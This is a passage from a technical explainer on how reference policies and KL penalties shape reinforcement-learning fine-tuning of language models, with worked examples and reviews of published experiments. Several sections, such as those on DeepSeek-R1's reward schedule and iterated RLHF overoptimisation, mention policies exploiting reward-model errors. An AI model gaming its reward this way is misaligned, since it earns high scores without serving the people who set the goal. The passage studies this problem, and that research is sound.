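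The next batch comes from a newer policy, so the ratio starts again at 1. If ε is 0.2 and a response consists of one token, each batch can raise its probability by 20%, and 51 batches can take it from 0.0001 to nearly 1. The limit is much weaker for longer responses because it applies to each token separately. Raising the probability of each of 1,000 tokens by 20% makes the whole response about 10⁷⁹ times as likely. The 20% limit is also not strict, since updates for other tokens can push a clipped token's probability further.

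In some loops, clipping has little effect even within a batch. A loop that makes only one update per batch never clips, because the ratio is still 1 for every token when that update is computed. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an ε of 10 for its first reinforcement-learning stage, which lets a token become 11 times as likely before clipping applies and never clips a decrease, because ratios can't be negative. DeepSeek-AI chose this wide range because a lower ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and could harm performance.

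Some newer methods drop a token from the update when the sampler and the current policy assign it probabilities that are too far apart. Lambert describes versions of this in GLM-5 and Kimi K3. These methods also measure distance from a sampler that keeps changing. Huang and colleagues conclude that clipping complements a KL penalty but does not replace it, because only the penalty defines a target.

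Without that target, the formula for k rounds does not apply exactly. An exact round multiplies the odds of C against B by the same factor however rare C is, while plain gradient steps favour common responses. In the simplest case, where each response has its own parameter, the step for a response is proportional to its current probability, so a rare C gains very little at first. The policy may never follow the path of exact reweighting, but nothing in the objective prevents the probability of low-scoring responses from falling towards zero.

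The reward alone can slow training. DAPO skips a question when all the responses in its group are right or all are wrong. With groups of 16 and a pass rate of 99%, it would skip the question 85% of the time. Lambert shows a training run of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with no KL penalty. The reward kept rising over about a million responses, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. This is roughly what a pass-or-fail reward should produce once few failures remain.

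### Named methods by reference policy

The next table sorts the methods by their usual form. "Settles" means the penalty sets the tilt's limit, and "compounds" means the tilt grows with each new reference.

| Method | Source of responses | KL reference | Accumulated tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-style RLHF | Latest policy | Base policy | Settles |
| DPO | Stored pairs | Base policy | Settles |
| Online DPO | Latest policy | Base policy | Settles |
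| A*-PO | Latest policy | Base policy | Settles |
| SPO | Latest and older policies | Base policy | Settles |
| Iterative GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* | Latest policy | Policy at the start of each outer iteration | Compounds, with changing rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Policy up to 15 updates old | Latest policy, copied every 400 steps | Compounds |
| ProRL | Latest policy | Recent policy, copied when progress stalls | Compounds |
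| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | Recent policy | The same recent policy | Compounds |
| REBEL, on-policy | Latest policy | Latest policy | Compounds |
| Trust Region DPO | Stored pairs | Recent policy | Compounds |
| KLPO | Recent checkpoints | The checkpoint that wrote each response | Compounds, more slowly with older data |
| STaR, ReST-EM | Latest policy | None, but the sampler acts as the prior | Compounds, except under a fixed filter |
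| DAPO, Olmo 3, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 | Recent policies | None | No set limit and no exact formula |

A small change in configuration can move a method to another row of the table. PPO compounds if it periodically resets its reference to the current policy, and REBEL settles if it keeps the base policy in its denominator.

### Classifying an unfamiliar loop

Whether weighted fine-tuning has a fixed or moving reference depends on which policy generates the responses and whether the loss corrects for it. The base policy stays the prior only if it generates the responses or the weights correct for the policy that does. Methods that fit log-ratios don't need this correction.

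For penalised reinforcement learning and log-ratio methods, the code that loads or copies the reference model shows which policy the penalty refers to. The reference is fixed if the code copies it once before training, and moving if the code refreshes the copy. In the moving case, the number of refreshes matters as well as β. If the code has no reference model, it helps to check whether the loss contains the sampler's probability as a regression term, as in Kimi K2, or only as a ratio for clipping.

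When the documentation is unclear, developers who still have the base model can measure the tilt directly. On the curve of exact policies, the logarithm of a response's density ratio equals a·r minus a constant. Developers can score stored responses to one prompt with both models and plot this logarithm against the reward. The slope is the tilt, a. After five exact rounds at β = 1 in the running example, C's logarithm is 2.5 higher than B's and its reward is 0.5 higher, which gives a tilt of 5. With a pass-or-fail reward, developers need only the pass rates. A rise from 1% to 60% multiplies the odds of passing by about 148, which also gives a tilt of 5. If the points are far from any straight line, the policy is not on the curve and no single effective temperature describes it.

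**What ends training?** With a fixed reference, a long run can end because the policy has reached its target. With a moving reference, or none, the stopping point also determines the final tilt, unless the reward no longer distinguishes between the policy's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using a step limit this way. In the second reinforcement-learning stage, which lasted 1,700 steps, DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards from its reward models only in the last 400 steps, to keep the policy from exploiting those models' errors.

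## Finite samples and imperfect fitting

The formula gives the same policy for ten rounds at β = 1 as for one round at β = 0.1, assuming that each round has access to every possible response and that the model fits its target exactly. A real round has only a few samples per prompt and limited training, so the two procedures can give very different policies. The ten rounds at β = 1 often come closer to the policy given by the formula.

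### Responses missing from the samples

Weighted fine-tuning can raise the weight of a response only if that response is in the dataset. Shu and colleagues calculate what a missing response costs. Let S be the set of stored responses to a prompt, and let π*(S) be the total probability that the one-shot target gives them. For any policy π that produces only responses in S,

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π* restricted to S) + log( 1/π*(S) )

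where "restricted to S" means that the target's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 over S. The best such policy makes the first term zero, but nothing done with the stored data can reduce the second. Since missing the target by some divergence costs β times that divergence, the loss in reward minus penalty is at least

β · log( 1 / covered mass )

In the running example at β = 0.05, the target assigns 96% of the probability to C, the rare top-scoring response. A thousand samples from the base policy miss C about 90% of the time, and a dataset without C covers only 4.3% of the target's probability. The resulting loss is 0.157, out of an optimal value of 1.04. At β = 1, the loss from omitting C is only 0.0004, because the target assigns C very little probability.

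Finding a rare response takes many samples. If a successful response has base probability p, the chance that N samples all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ, so developers need roughly log(1/δ)/p samples to keep that chance below δ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, that is about 300 samples at p = 0.01 and about 30,000 for C. Training for more epochs (passes through the same data) improves the fit to the stored samples but doesn't add the missing responses to the data.

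The theorem assumes that the trained model can produce only stored responses. In practice, training on one correct solution usually makes a language model more likely to write similar ones, and long solutions almost never match word for word. The theorem's result is therefore more informative about kinds of response than about exact texts.

### Sharp weights use few of the samples

Even when the dataset contains some successes, a small β puts nearly all the weight on them. The effective sample size measures this concentration as the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise estimate. For N weighted samples, it is N/C₂, where C₂ is the average squared weight after rescaling the weights to average 1.

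For a pass-or-fail reward with a pass rate p of 1%, C₂ is 1.03 at β = 1 and 99 at β = 0.1. A thousand samples are therefore worth about 970 at β = 1, but only about 10 at β = 0.1, which is roughly the number of samples that pass. Shu and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable when the target nearly always passes and the sampling policy rarely does, because C₂ is at least (1 − η)²/p if the target passes with probability at least 1 − η.

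Ten mild rounds avoid most of this loss of effective sample size. At β = 1 with a pass-or-fail reward, C₂ never exceeds 1.27, whatever the current pass rate, so each round's effective sample size is at least 79% of the number of samples drawn. The last round needs no more samples than the first because it reweights a policy that already succeeds often.

Developers can cap large weights to make training more stable, but a cap changes the target. If no response can have more than 10 times the average weight, no response can become more than 10 times as likely in one round. A pass rate of 1% can then rise to at most 10%, even if β is small enough that the uncapped target would be 99.6%.

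### Fresh samples from a better policy

Later rounds also have a better chance of finding successes. Suppose the base policy passes with probability 0.01 and the developers can draw 40 samples. If all 40 come from the base policy, the chance of at least one success is 33%. If they run five exact rounds at β = 1 with eight samples each, the pass rates at sampling time are 1%, 2.7%, 6.9%, 16.9% and 35.5%, and the chance of at least one success is 99.7%. Shu and colleagues prove that when the useful responses all score higher than the rest, exact rounds never do worse than a single batch of the same total size.

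With eight samples at a pass rate of 1%, the first round contains no success 92% of the time. All the rewards are then equal, so the samples give no information about which responses to favor, and the round can't make the exact step from 1% to 2.7%. If the model learned about each prompt only from that prompt's samples, its pass rate would stay at 1% until the first success. Five rounds of eight would then find at least one success 33% of the time, the same as one batch of 40.

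The advantage of fresh sampling therefore depends on learning that carries over between prompts. Among 1,000 similar prompts, about 77 have a success in the first round, and training on those may raise the pass rate on the other 923. How much it rises depends on what the problems have in common.

The next table shows how much the number of rounds can matter. It assumes a very large set of similar prompts with a base pass rate of 1% and a model that learns one pass rate for all of them. Each prompt has the same total weight because the developers divide exp(r/β) by its average over that prompt's samples. Shu and colleagues use this average as an estimate of Z in their method.

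| Procedure | Pass rate by the formula | Pass rate with finite samples |
|---|---|---|
| One round at β = 0.1, 8 samples per prompt | 99.6% | 7.7% |
| One round at β = 0.1, 80 samples per prompt | 99.6% | 55% |
| Ten rounds at β = 1, 8 samples per prompt each | 99.6% | 98% |

In the severe round, prompts with at least one success contribute almost only successes and the rest contribute only failures, so the pass rate can't exceed the share of prompts with a success. The mild rounds also fall slightly short, each adding between 0.81 and 0.92 to the accumulated tilt instead of 1, because dividing by the sample average reduces the weight of successes in batches that happen to have more of them than expected.

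Without that division, the severe round's target would be the correct 99.6% across the whole set of prompts. But 1% of the samples would carry 99.6% of the training weight, so the effective sample size would again be small.

Finite samples also delay C's growth. By the formula, C makes up 13% of responses after ten rounds at β = 1, but eight base-policy samples for one prompt have only a 0.08% chance of including C. If C is a solution specific to one problem, training may never sample it. If C is a trick that works on many prompts, 10,000 prompts with eight samples each would produce about eight examples in the first round, and the model could learn the trick from those.

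### Coverage collapse

Gradient methods can lose good responses even with unlimited samples. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Their analysis uses exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

One constructed example has a single prompt and a separate parameter for each response. The best response has a reward of 1 and a base probability of 1/6. The runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a base probability of 1/3, where ε is the target accuracy. About 1/ε other responses have a reward of 0 and share the remaining half of the probability. The base policy is a good starting point because it gives the best response once in six attempts on average.

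REINFORCE changes each response's parameter by

learning rate · π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

The factor π(y) makes the runner-up's parameter rise faster than the best response's, because the runner-up is twice as common and its reward is only slightly lower. The runner-up gains most of the probability that the worthless responses lose, and the best response becomes rarer. Once the average reward is nearly 1 − 3ε, the best response has both a tiny probability and only a small advantage over the average, so its parameter hardly moves.

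According to the theorem, the probability of the best response must fall to the order of exp(−1/(4√ε)) before the policy can get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there. The number of steps this takes grows at least as fast as the inverse of that probability. The average reward rises at every step while the probability falls, so the fall can't be detected from a reward curve.

For ε = 0.0001, the probability of the best response falls below one in 10 billion, and training takes more than 50 billion steps at the highest learning rate the theorem covers. However, the runner-up earns 0.9997, so the delay affects only the last 0.03% of the reward. At ε = 0.01, the theorem's lower bound on the loss of coverage is too weak to imply any collapse. The theorem shows that good initial coverage does not guarantee fast training, but not that ordinary runs slow down this much.

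A KL penalty toward the base policy doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalised optimum can be within ε of the maximum only if β is at most about 2.2ε, and a penalty that weak allows the policy to move far from the base. The penalty pulls back strongly only once the best response has become exponentially rare. The pull on a response y is also multiplied by π(y), so it acts slowly on a response that rare.

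The fixed-reference target is sound in this example. Weighted fine-tuning on base-policy samples can train the policy toward it directly, and best-of-n finds the best response within a few attempts. The problem arises while gradient updates are moving the policy toward the target.

Huang and colleagues also ran a milder version with exact gradients. The best response had a reward of 1 and a base probability of 1/16, the second best had a reward of 0.8 and a base probability of 1/3, and 100 others had a reward of 0. Ten steps of their update, without the KL penalty, raise the average reward from 0.33 to 0.61 but lower the best response's probability from 6.3% to 3.5%. One exact round at β = 1.28, the value they used for a moving reference, would raise that probability to 10%.

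With a fixed reference and β = 0.042, REINFORCE needed 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. With β = 1.28 and a new reference every 100 steps, it needed 2,911. Exact rounds at that β would also reach 0.99 in the 30th round, so 100 steps were enough to nearly complete each round. Replacing the reference every 10 steps reduced the total to 520 steps. Those shorter rounds were incomplete, and the run needed 52 of them, but each took only a tenth as many steps.

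### How accurate each round must be

A larger β makes each round easier because the target stays close to the reference. No response is much rarer under the current policy than under the target, so the gradient remains informative. Moving the reference lets the policy continue past that target. The remaining question is how much error a round can contain before the policy starts to lose good responses.

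Huang and colleagues prove that T approximate rounds are enough if the divergence of each new policy from its exact target, KL(new policy‖target), is at most

1 / ( 64 · C_base · T² · log(eT) )

where C_base is the average number of attempts the base policy needs to produce a top-scoring response. The final policy is then within β · log(2·C_base)/T of the maximum reward, almost the same as the bound for exact rounds. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives the top responses at least half their base probability. For ten rounds, "most" means at least 72% of prompts.

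With C_base = 100 and ten rounds, the tolerance is about 0.0000005. At a pass rate of 50%, that allows an error of only about 0.05 percentage points.

This direction of the divergence increases very little when a rare response is lost. Reducing a response's probability p by a small fraction f adds only about p·f²/2 to the divergence. If p is 1%, ten rounds that each remove a tenth of the response's current probability leave it with 35% of its original probability, yet each round adds at most about 0.00005 to the divergence. A guarantee based on this divergence must therefore become stricter as good responses become rarer and as the number of rounds grows. Weighted fine-tuning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which is more sensitive to such losses.

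The tolerance theorem covers any kind of policy but doesn't show that training can meet the tolerance. Huang and colleagues prove that it can for softmax linear policies, whose features stay fixed during training. For a version of PPO with reference resets and no clipping, the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to C_base/ε³, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the features and rewards. Shared features also let these policies apply what they learn from one prompt to another. Real networks, however, change their features during training, and the theory treats a whole response as a single choice.

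Huang and colleagues note that developers often take only one to four gradient steps before collecting new data, and either omit the KL penalty or set it as they would for a fixed reference. Based on the theory, they instead recommend a stronger penalty toward the latest reference and enough steps to solve each round fairly well. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so looser training may still succeed, as it did in the run with incomplete rounds of 10 steps.

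### Errors that average out and errors that accumulate

Suppose the reward is uncertain, and round i uses r + eᵢ, where eᵢ is that round's error for each response. If the rounds are otherwise exact, then

πₖ(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp( (k·r(y) + e₁(y) + … + eₖ(y)) / β )

The true reward's total contribution grows in proportion to k. Independent errors with an average of zero partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of k.

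Suppose two responses have true rewards that differ by 0.1, and a judge rescores both in every round with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.5. After one round, the better response has gained on the other only 56% of the time, compared with 92% after 100 rounds. One round at β/100 would magnify the error along with the reward, so the better response would still gain only 56% of the time. Scoring each response 100 times and averaging the scores before that round would work as well as the 100 rounds.

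Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues established this effect for reinforcement learning in tasks with many successive actions in *Leverage the Average* (2020). They studied value iteration, which repeatedly re-estimates the long-run reward expected from each action. A KL penalty toward the previous policy implicitly averages these estimates, so their bound on the final error contains an average of the estimation errors, whereas earlier bounds let the errors accumulate. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review, which summarizes the referees' assessments, the method also converges when the errors are independent and average zero. Standard approximate dynamic programming does not guarantee convergence under those conditions. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks.

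The averaging also occurs when a second penalty limits the total tilt. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a policy with an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from its predecessor. Old estimates fade geometrically, as in the double-penalty loop described earlier. With τ = 0.1 for the base penalty and λ = 0.9 for the penalty for moving away from the latest policy, each estimate has 0.9 times the weight of the next one. Independent errors then affect the settled policy 23% as much as the error in a single estimate would. Increasing λ averages over more rounds but slows convergence.

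These results assume that errors are independent across rounds, so they don't apply to a consistent bug in the scorer. Errors also persist when successive rounds reuse data or when a learned estimate starts from the parameters of the previous one.

Imperfect fitting is another source of error, and its effects can build up when the reference moves. The fitted policy becomes the next round's prior, so any mistake in its log-probabilities passes into every later target. If fine-tuning adds 0.05 to the log-odds of short answers over long ones each round, 50 rounds multiply those odds by about 12, even if length doesn't affect the reward. With a fixed reference, the next target doesn't contain the mistake, so further training can correct it.

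Shu and colleagues bound the effect of fitting errors on the average reward over all rounds. They define drift as how much farther the fitted policy is from a chosen comparison policy than the policy from an exact step would have been. The bound on the reward shortfall includes β times the average drift per round. More rounds reduce the part of the bound that comes from the starting policy, but they don't reduce the drift term unless the fits become more accurate.

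Davey and colleagues avoid fitting errors by storing recent reward estimates and computing the policy directly from them. Exact averaging would require every past estimate, but they prove that a large enough fixed number can suffice. On small video-game tasks, storing more estimates improved performance until it was close to the exact method's. The approach needs a short list of possible actions, so it doesn't apply directly to whole responses from a language model.

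### Random loss of variety

Training on a finite sample can change the odds between equally rewarded responses, which an exact round would preserve. Suppose a model writes fifteen correct algebraic solutions to a problem for every correct geometric one, all with the same reward, and each round trains on eight correct samples. There is a 60% chance that the first eight include no geometric solution. A model that fits those samples exactly stops writing geometric solutions, and later rounds cannot recover them.

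Biologists call the same process genetic drift, in which a small population loses variants by chance. If each round has n correct samples, the chance that two correct answers use different methods falls on average by a fraction 1/n per round. This chance halves about every five rounds with n = 8, and about every 700 with n = 1,000. The drift favors neither method, so over many separate prompts, about one in sixteen ends with only geometric solutions and the rest with only algebraic ones. The dataset as a whole would still have the original ratio of methods, even though every prompt had lost its variety.

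The drift is slower when learning carries over between prompts, because the relevant n is then closer to the number of correct samples in the whole dataset. The same carry-over makes fresh sampling useful. A model that learns mostly general habits keeps its variety longer than one that memorises a few answers to each problem.

The reference policy determines whether anything opposes the drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence from a reference into changes in the overall pass rate, the mix of correct responses, and the mix of wrong ones. A full penalty toward the base policy therefore pulls the mix of correct responses back toward fifteen to one, while a penalty on the pass rate alone has no effect on that mix. A moving reference provides no lasting pull either, because each replacement makes the latest mix the new standard.

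Policy gradients add a systematic bias to this random drift, because they favor responses that are already common. Suppose the base pass rate is 10%, each of the two methods has one parameter, and the failures are spread over a great many rare responses. With small, exact gradient steps and no KL penalty, the ratio of algebraic to geometric solutions rises from 15 to about 134 when the pass rate reaches 50%, and to about 13,000 when it reaches 99%.

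Together these effects could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' model, rewarded equally for writing 1 or 2, nearly always settled on one number. The gradient's bias would favor the base model's usual choice, and sampling noise could account for any run that settled on the other. With exact training, their fixed reference would eventually have restored the base odds, but a weak penalty is very slow to raise the probability of a response that has almost disappeared.

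### Why filtered loops keep improving

With a fixed pass-or-fail filter, one round of exact fitting would reach the filtered distribution. Loops such as STaR and ReST-EM often improve for longer, partly because one round of fine-tuning rarely reaches its target. Suppose the base model passes 20% of the time and each round moves it 30% of the way to the filtered distribution. Its pass rate rises to 44%, 61% and 73% over the first three rounds. The filtered distribution is the same in each round, so the model is still approaching the first round's target, and its effective temperature is not falling.

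The other reason is that a finite sample can miss rare successes. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset have a pass rate of 50% and half have a pass rate of 0.1%. With eight samples per prompt, nearly every easy prompt contributes to the first round, but only 0.8% of the hard ones do. The filter discards the rest, even though the exact calculation includes their successes. If training on the easy prompts raises the hard ones to a 1% pass rate, 7.7% of them contribute to the second round. Each round can then train on prompts for which the previous round sampled no successes.

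More training on the first round's data may correct an incomplete fit, but only new samples can supply successes on prompts missing from that data. Both stop helping once the model passes nearly every prompt it can learn to solve. Sampling noise persists, so further rounds can keep reducing variety without raising the pass rate.

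## Experiments that compare fixed and moving references

Because real rounds are inexact, experiments are needed to show whether a fixed or a moving reference works better. A fair trial gives both loops about the same accumulated tilt toward the reward. Otherwise the loop with the moving reference accumulates more tilt, which alone may explain a higher score. Few published trials control for this.

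### A direct test on summarisation

Ackermann and colleagues came closest. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, then trained a smaller reward model on those labels, whose scores served as the proxy reward. After training the policies, they used the gold model to measure how often each policy's summary beat the one in the dataset.

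The reinforcement-learning runs used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their spread. In runs with resets, the latest policy replaced the reference every 200 gradient steps. The researchers tuned β separately for each method. For Pythia 1B, a small open model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
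|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| Trust Region DPO (resets) | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made almost no difference for the fourth. Pythia 1B with resets beat the larger Pythia with a fixed reference. With DPO, resets changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction. The table has no error bars, so the small differences are weak evidence of an effect.

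If resets helped only by sharpening the target, a lower β with a fixed reference should have worked as well. For Pythia 1B, no value of β did. In the comparison mentioned earlier, between β = 0.06 and resets at β = 0.3, the run with resets had a much higher gold reward despite a similar proxy reward. On the curve of exact policies, the average proxy reward determines the tilt, and the tilt determines the policy. Two runs with equal proxy rewards and different gold rewards therefore can't both be on the curve. (The comparison is also slightly uneven. It takes place at step 1,200, when a sixth period would have raised the tilt to 20, while the fixed-reference target has a tilt of 16.7.)

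Another control kept the original reference but lowered the penalty to β/i in period i, which gives each period the same exact optimum as resets would. This did notably better than any constant β, but not as well as resets. Part of the benefit of resets therefore comes from sharpening the target gradually, which doesn't require a moving reference. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest to the updated reference, which keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous period, whereas the scheduled penalty still pulls it toward the starting model.

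The form of the penalty may also matter. The researchers used the standard KL estimate from TRL, a public training library, and placed it in the loss. For GRPO, this is normally the estimate that in effect reverses the divergence, so lowering β would not have been equivalent to resetting the reference.

### Flatter optima

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the higher gold reward to training ending in a flat region, where small changes barely affect the reward. When a proxy reward differs sharply between two nearly identical responses, it is probably wrong about one of them, because true quality tends to change gradually. A policy in a flat region seldom produces such pairs, so the reward model should be more accurate there.

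They tracked this during a Pythia 1B run. To measure sharpness, they perturbed the model's parameters in 32 random ways and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward. They also had the gold model label fresh pairs of outputs to check how well the proxy still predicted its preferences. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, and sharpness and the reward model's error fell with it, so the next period began with a more accurate reward model.

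On this account, developers should keep training for a while after the reward stops rising, whereas ProRL resets as soon as it stalls. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer periods between resets generally gave more gold reward for the same divergence from the starting model, despite allowing fewer resets. Short periods did better in the exact-gradient simulation by Huang and colleagues, but it measured how fast a policy reached a high reward when the reward was correct. Short periods may therefore save steps when the reward is reliable, but they may reduce accuracy otherwise.

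The theory behind the explanation assumes that responses vary continuously, like the movements of a robot arm, and that the true reward changes smoothly with them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance between two texts is hard to define, and that a region can be flat and still have the wrong reward. They also tested flatness more directly by penalising the size of the gradient, with no KL penalty and no resets. In their later experiments, this method usually beat both fixed and moving references. This result supports the importance of flatness but also suggests that moving the reference is an indirect way to achieve it.

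They speculate that resets did little for DPO because it has no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. Another possible reason is that Trust Region DPO trains on stored pairs, so updating the reference increases the tilt without adding responses from the improved policy.

### Instruction following

The advantage largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results.

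| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times for the 1.5B model, including the initial fine-tuning and the reward model. The fixed reference scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%. Resets scored higher only in the run with the most accurate reward model. Each method's score varied by more than 13 points between runs, so a gap of three or four points in a single run is weak evidence for a difference between the methods.

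The 3B comparison may also have been unequal in tilt. Its runs lasted at most 500 steps, enough for two resets if each period lasts 200 steps. The researchers tried β between 0.2 and 0.4 for resets, so the tilt could not have exceeded 15 even if the shortened third period had reached its target. The fixed-reference runs used β of 0.05 or 0.1, which give target tilts of 20 or 10. Resets may therefore have done worse at 3B because the tilt was too small rather than because resetting is flawed.

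### Mathematics and search

In an earlier comparison from 2024, Xiong and colleagues trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B, now an old model, on mathematics for three rounds of multi-turn DPO, with new solutions in each round. The next table also shows the tilt that the formula would give after three exact rounds.

| Reference | KL coefficient | Tilt by the formula | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0 | 77.5% | 46.1% |
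| Fixed | 0.1 | 10 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Updated each round | 0.5 | 6 | 82.8% | 49.7% |
| Updated each round | 0.1 | 30 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Updated each round | 0.01 | 300 | 81.7% | 50.1% |

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH consists of harder competition problems. Xiong and colleagues suggest that updating the reference helps because correct solutions make up a small part of the possible responses, so variety matters less than in conversation. Extra tilt can't fully explain the improvement, because the updated reference at a coefficient of 0.5 had a lower nominal tilt than the fixed reference and still scored higher on both tests.

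The fixed-reference result is also oddly low. The two procedures have the same reference in the first round, after which the main run at 0.1 had already reached 81.5% and 49.1%. More rounds toward an unchanged target shouldn't lower accuracy, so noise or some detail of the later rounds probably accounts for part of the gap. Xiong and colleagues tried the fixed reference at only one coefficient and did not run it at 0.033, which would have matched the tilt of their best model.

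They attribute the weaker result at 0.01 to a rapid loss of variety, which made samples in later rounds less informative. Another comparison supports this, since drawing 10 of every 30 solutions from the previous round's model, instead of all 30 from the latest, raised the final MATH score from 49.5% to 51.2%.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, tested a reference whose parameters moved 1% of the way toward the policy's every ten steps. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and tested it on seven datasets. Average accuracy was 31.2% with GRPO's fixed reference and 34.8% with the moving one, and accuracy rose on every dataset, by 0.3 to 6.6 points. Their best result, 42.5%, also depended on a more precise way of computing the KL penalty, so most of the gain over 31.2% did not come from the moving reference.

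A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. The paper's discussion attributes this gain to the moving reference, although its abstract attributes it to both changes together.

Zhang and Ba used β = 0.001, which gives even the fixed-reference optimum a tilt of 1,000 or more. Neither run would have come close to its target, so a sharper final target can't explain the improvement. The moving reference more likely weakened the penalty's pull on the policy as it moved away from the base model. It did so gradually, since the original parameters would still make up 61% of the average after 500 steps. A fixed reference with a smaller β might have had the same effect, though Zhang and Ba found that some penalty was needed to keep training from collapsing.

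### Fresh samples for weighted fine-tuning

Shu and colleagues compared one-shot fine-tuning, which uses a single dataset from the base model, with a version that generates new data from the latest policy and uses that policy as the next reference. Both methods use exponential weights. The table gives each method's best score and its score at the last checkpoint available for both methods.

| Model and test | Start | One-shot, best | Refreshed, best | One-shot, last | Refreshed, last |
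|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 48.29 | 54.44 | 55.46 | 51.78 | 54.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 87.72 | 90.67 | 91.69 | 90.67 | 91.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 92.03 | 95.12 | 96.39 | 92.04 | 94.37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HumanEval | 89.39 | 92.39 | 94.13 | 91.96 | 94.13 |

The refreshed version scored higher in all four comparisons, but these are single runs with unequal budgets, and the best checkpoints were chosen by their test scores. The gain from 95.12 to 96.39 is about 17 more correct answers on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, or 1.6 standard errors if the two scores were independent samples. Changing the weights mattered at least as much as refreshing the data. For Qwen3-8B, switching from raw rewards to exponential weights added 1.44 points on GSM8K, and refreshing added another 1.02.

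The one-shot Qwen3.5-9B run lost almost all of its gain on GSM8K between steps 16,000 and 24,000. Its exact target had not changed, so the decline probably came from overfitting to a fixed set of responses. New data slowed this decline but may also have changed the tilt. A third run could separate the effect on overfitting from the effect on the tilt by sampling from the latest policy and correcting the weights so that the target stayed tied to the base model.

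### Different starting points for each round

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied loops that also retrain the reward model in each round, on new preferences about the latest policy's responses. A larger reward model again provided these preferences in place of people. They trained a small Pythia model for four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps, with eight random seeds for nearly every setting. Each round began from the original fine-tuned model, from the latest policy, or from an average of the last round's starting and final parameters. When the starting point moved, the KL reference moved with it.

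Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice, but it limited how far a round could improve the policy. Policies that started from other weights often failed to recover if an early round had exploited its reward model. The summarisation results suggest the opposite, but this trial is better evidence about starting weights than about references, because the KL coefficient was 0.0001 and the penalty would have had little effect in any of the loops. Keeping all the earlier preference data when retraining the reward model also improved the results greatly.

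A moving reference scored higher in most of these trials, with AlpacaFarm and the restarts from the original model as the main exceptions. Greater tilt doesn't explain the pattern well. Easier optimisation and fresh samples remain plausible reasons, as the theory of inexact rounds suggests. The trials with separate rounds were all short. Two had three or four rounds and the longest summarisation runs had about seven, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 26 successive references. These trials therefore don't show what happens after dozens of rounds, when the formula allows a rare top-scoring response to dominate the model's output.

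### Pass@k and lost variety

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses to a question is correct, can test whether a trained model behaves like its base model at a lower temperature. With a correct pass-or-fail reward, exact tilting multiplies the odds of passing by eᵃ. On questions that the base model rarely solves, one response from the tilted model gives about the same chance of success as eᵃ responses from the base model, and pass@k can't fall for any k.

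Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with a base pass rate of 50%, and half are hard, with a base pass rate of 1%. The next table compares the base model with an exact tilt of 3 and with a collapsed model that has the same pass@1 but always repeats its answer to a given question.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25.5% | 57% | 96% |
| Exact tilt of 3 | 56% | 97% | almost 100% |
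| Collapsed | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Both trained models look equally good when they get one attempt. Given 256, the collapsed model does much worse than the base model.

Xiong and colleagues found that their training raised pass@k only for small k. Above 16 attempts, all their models, including the base model, scored about the same. An exactly tilted model would stay ahead of the base model until the base model had solved nearly everything it could. Either the base model had reached that point by 16 attempts, or a loss of variety cancelled the benefit of the higher pass rate. They conclude that training drew out knowledge the model already had.

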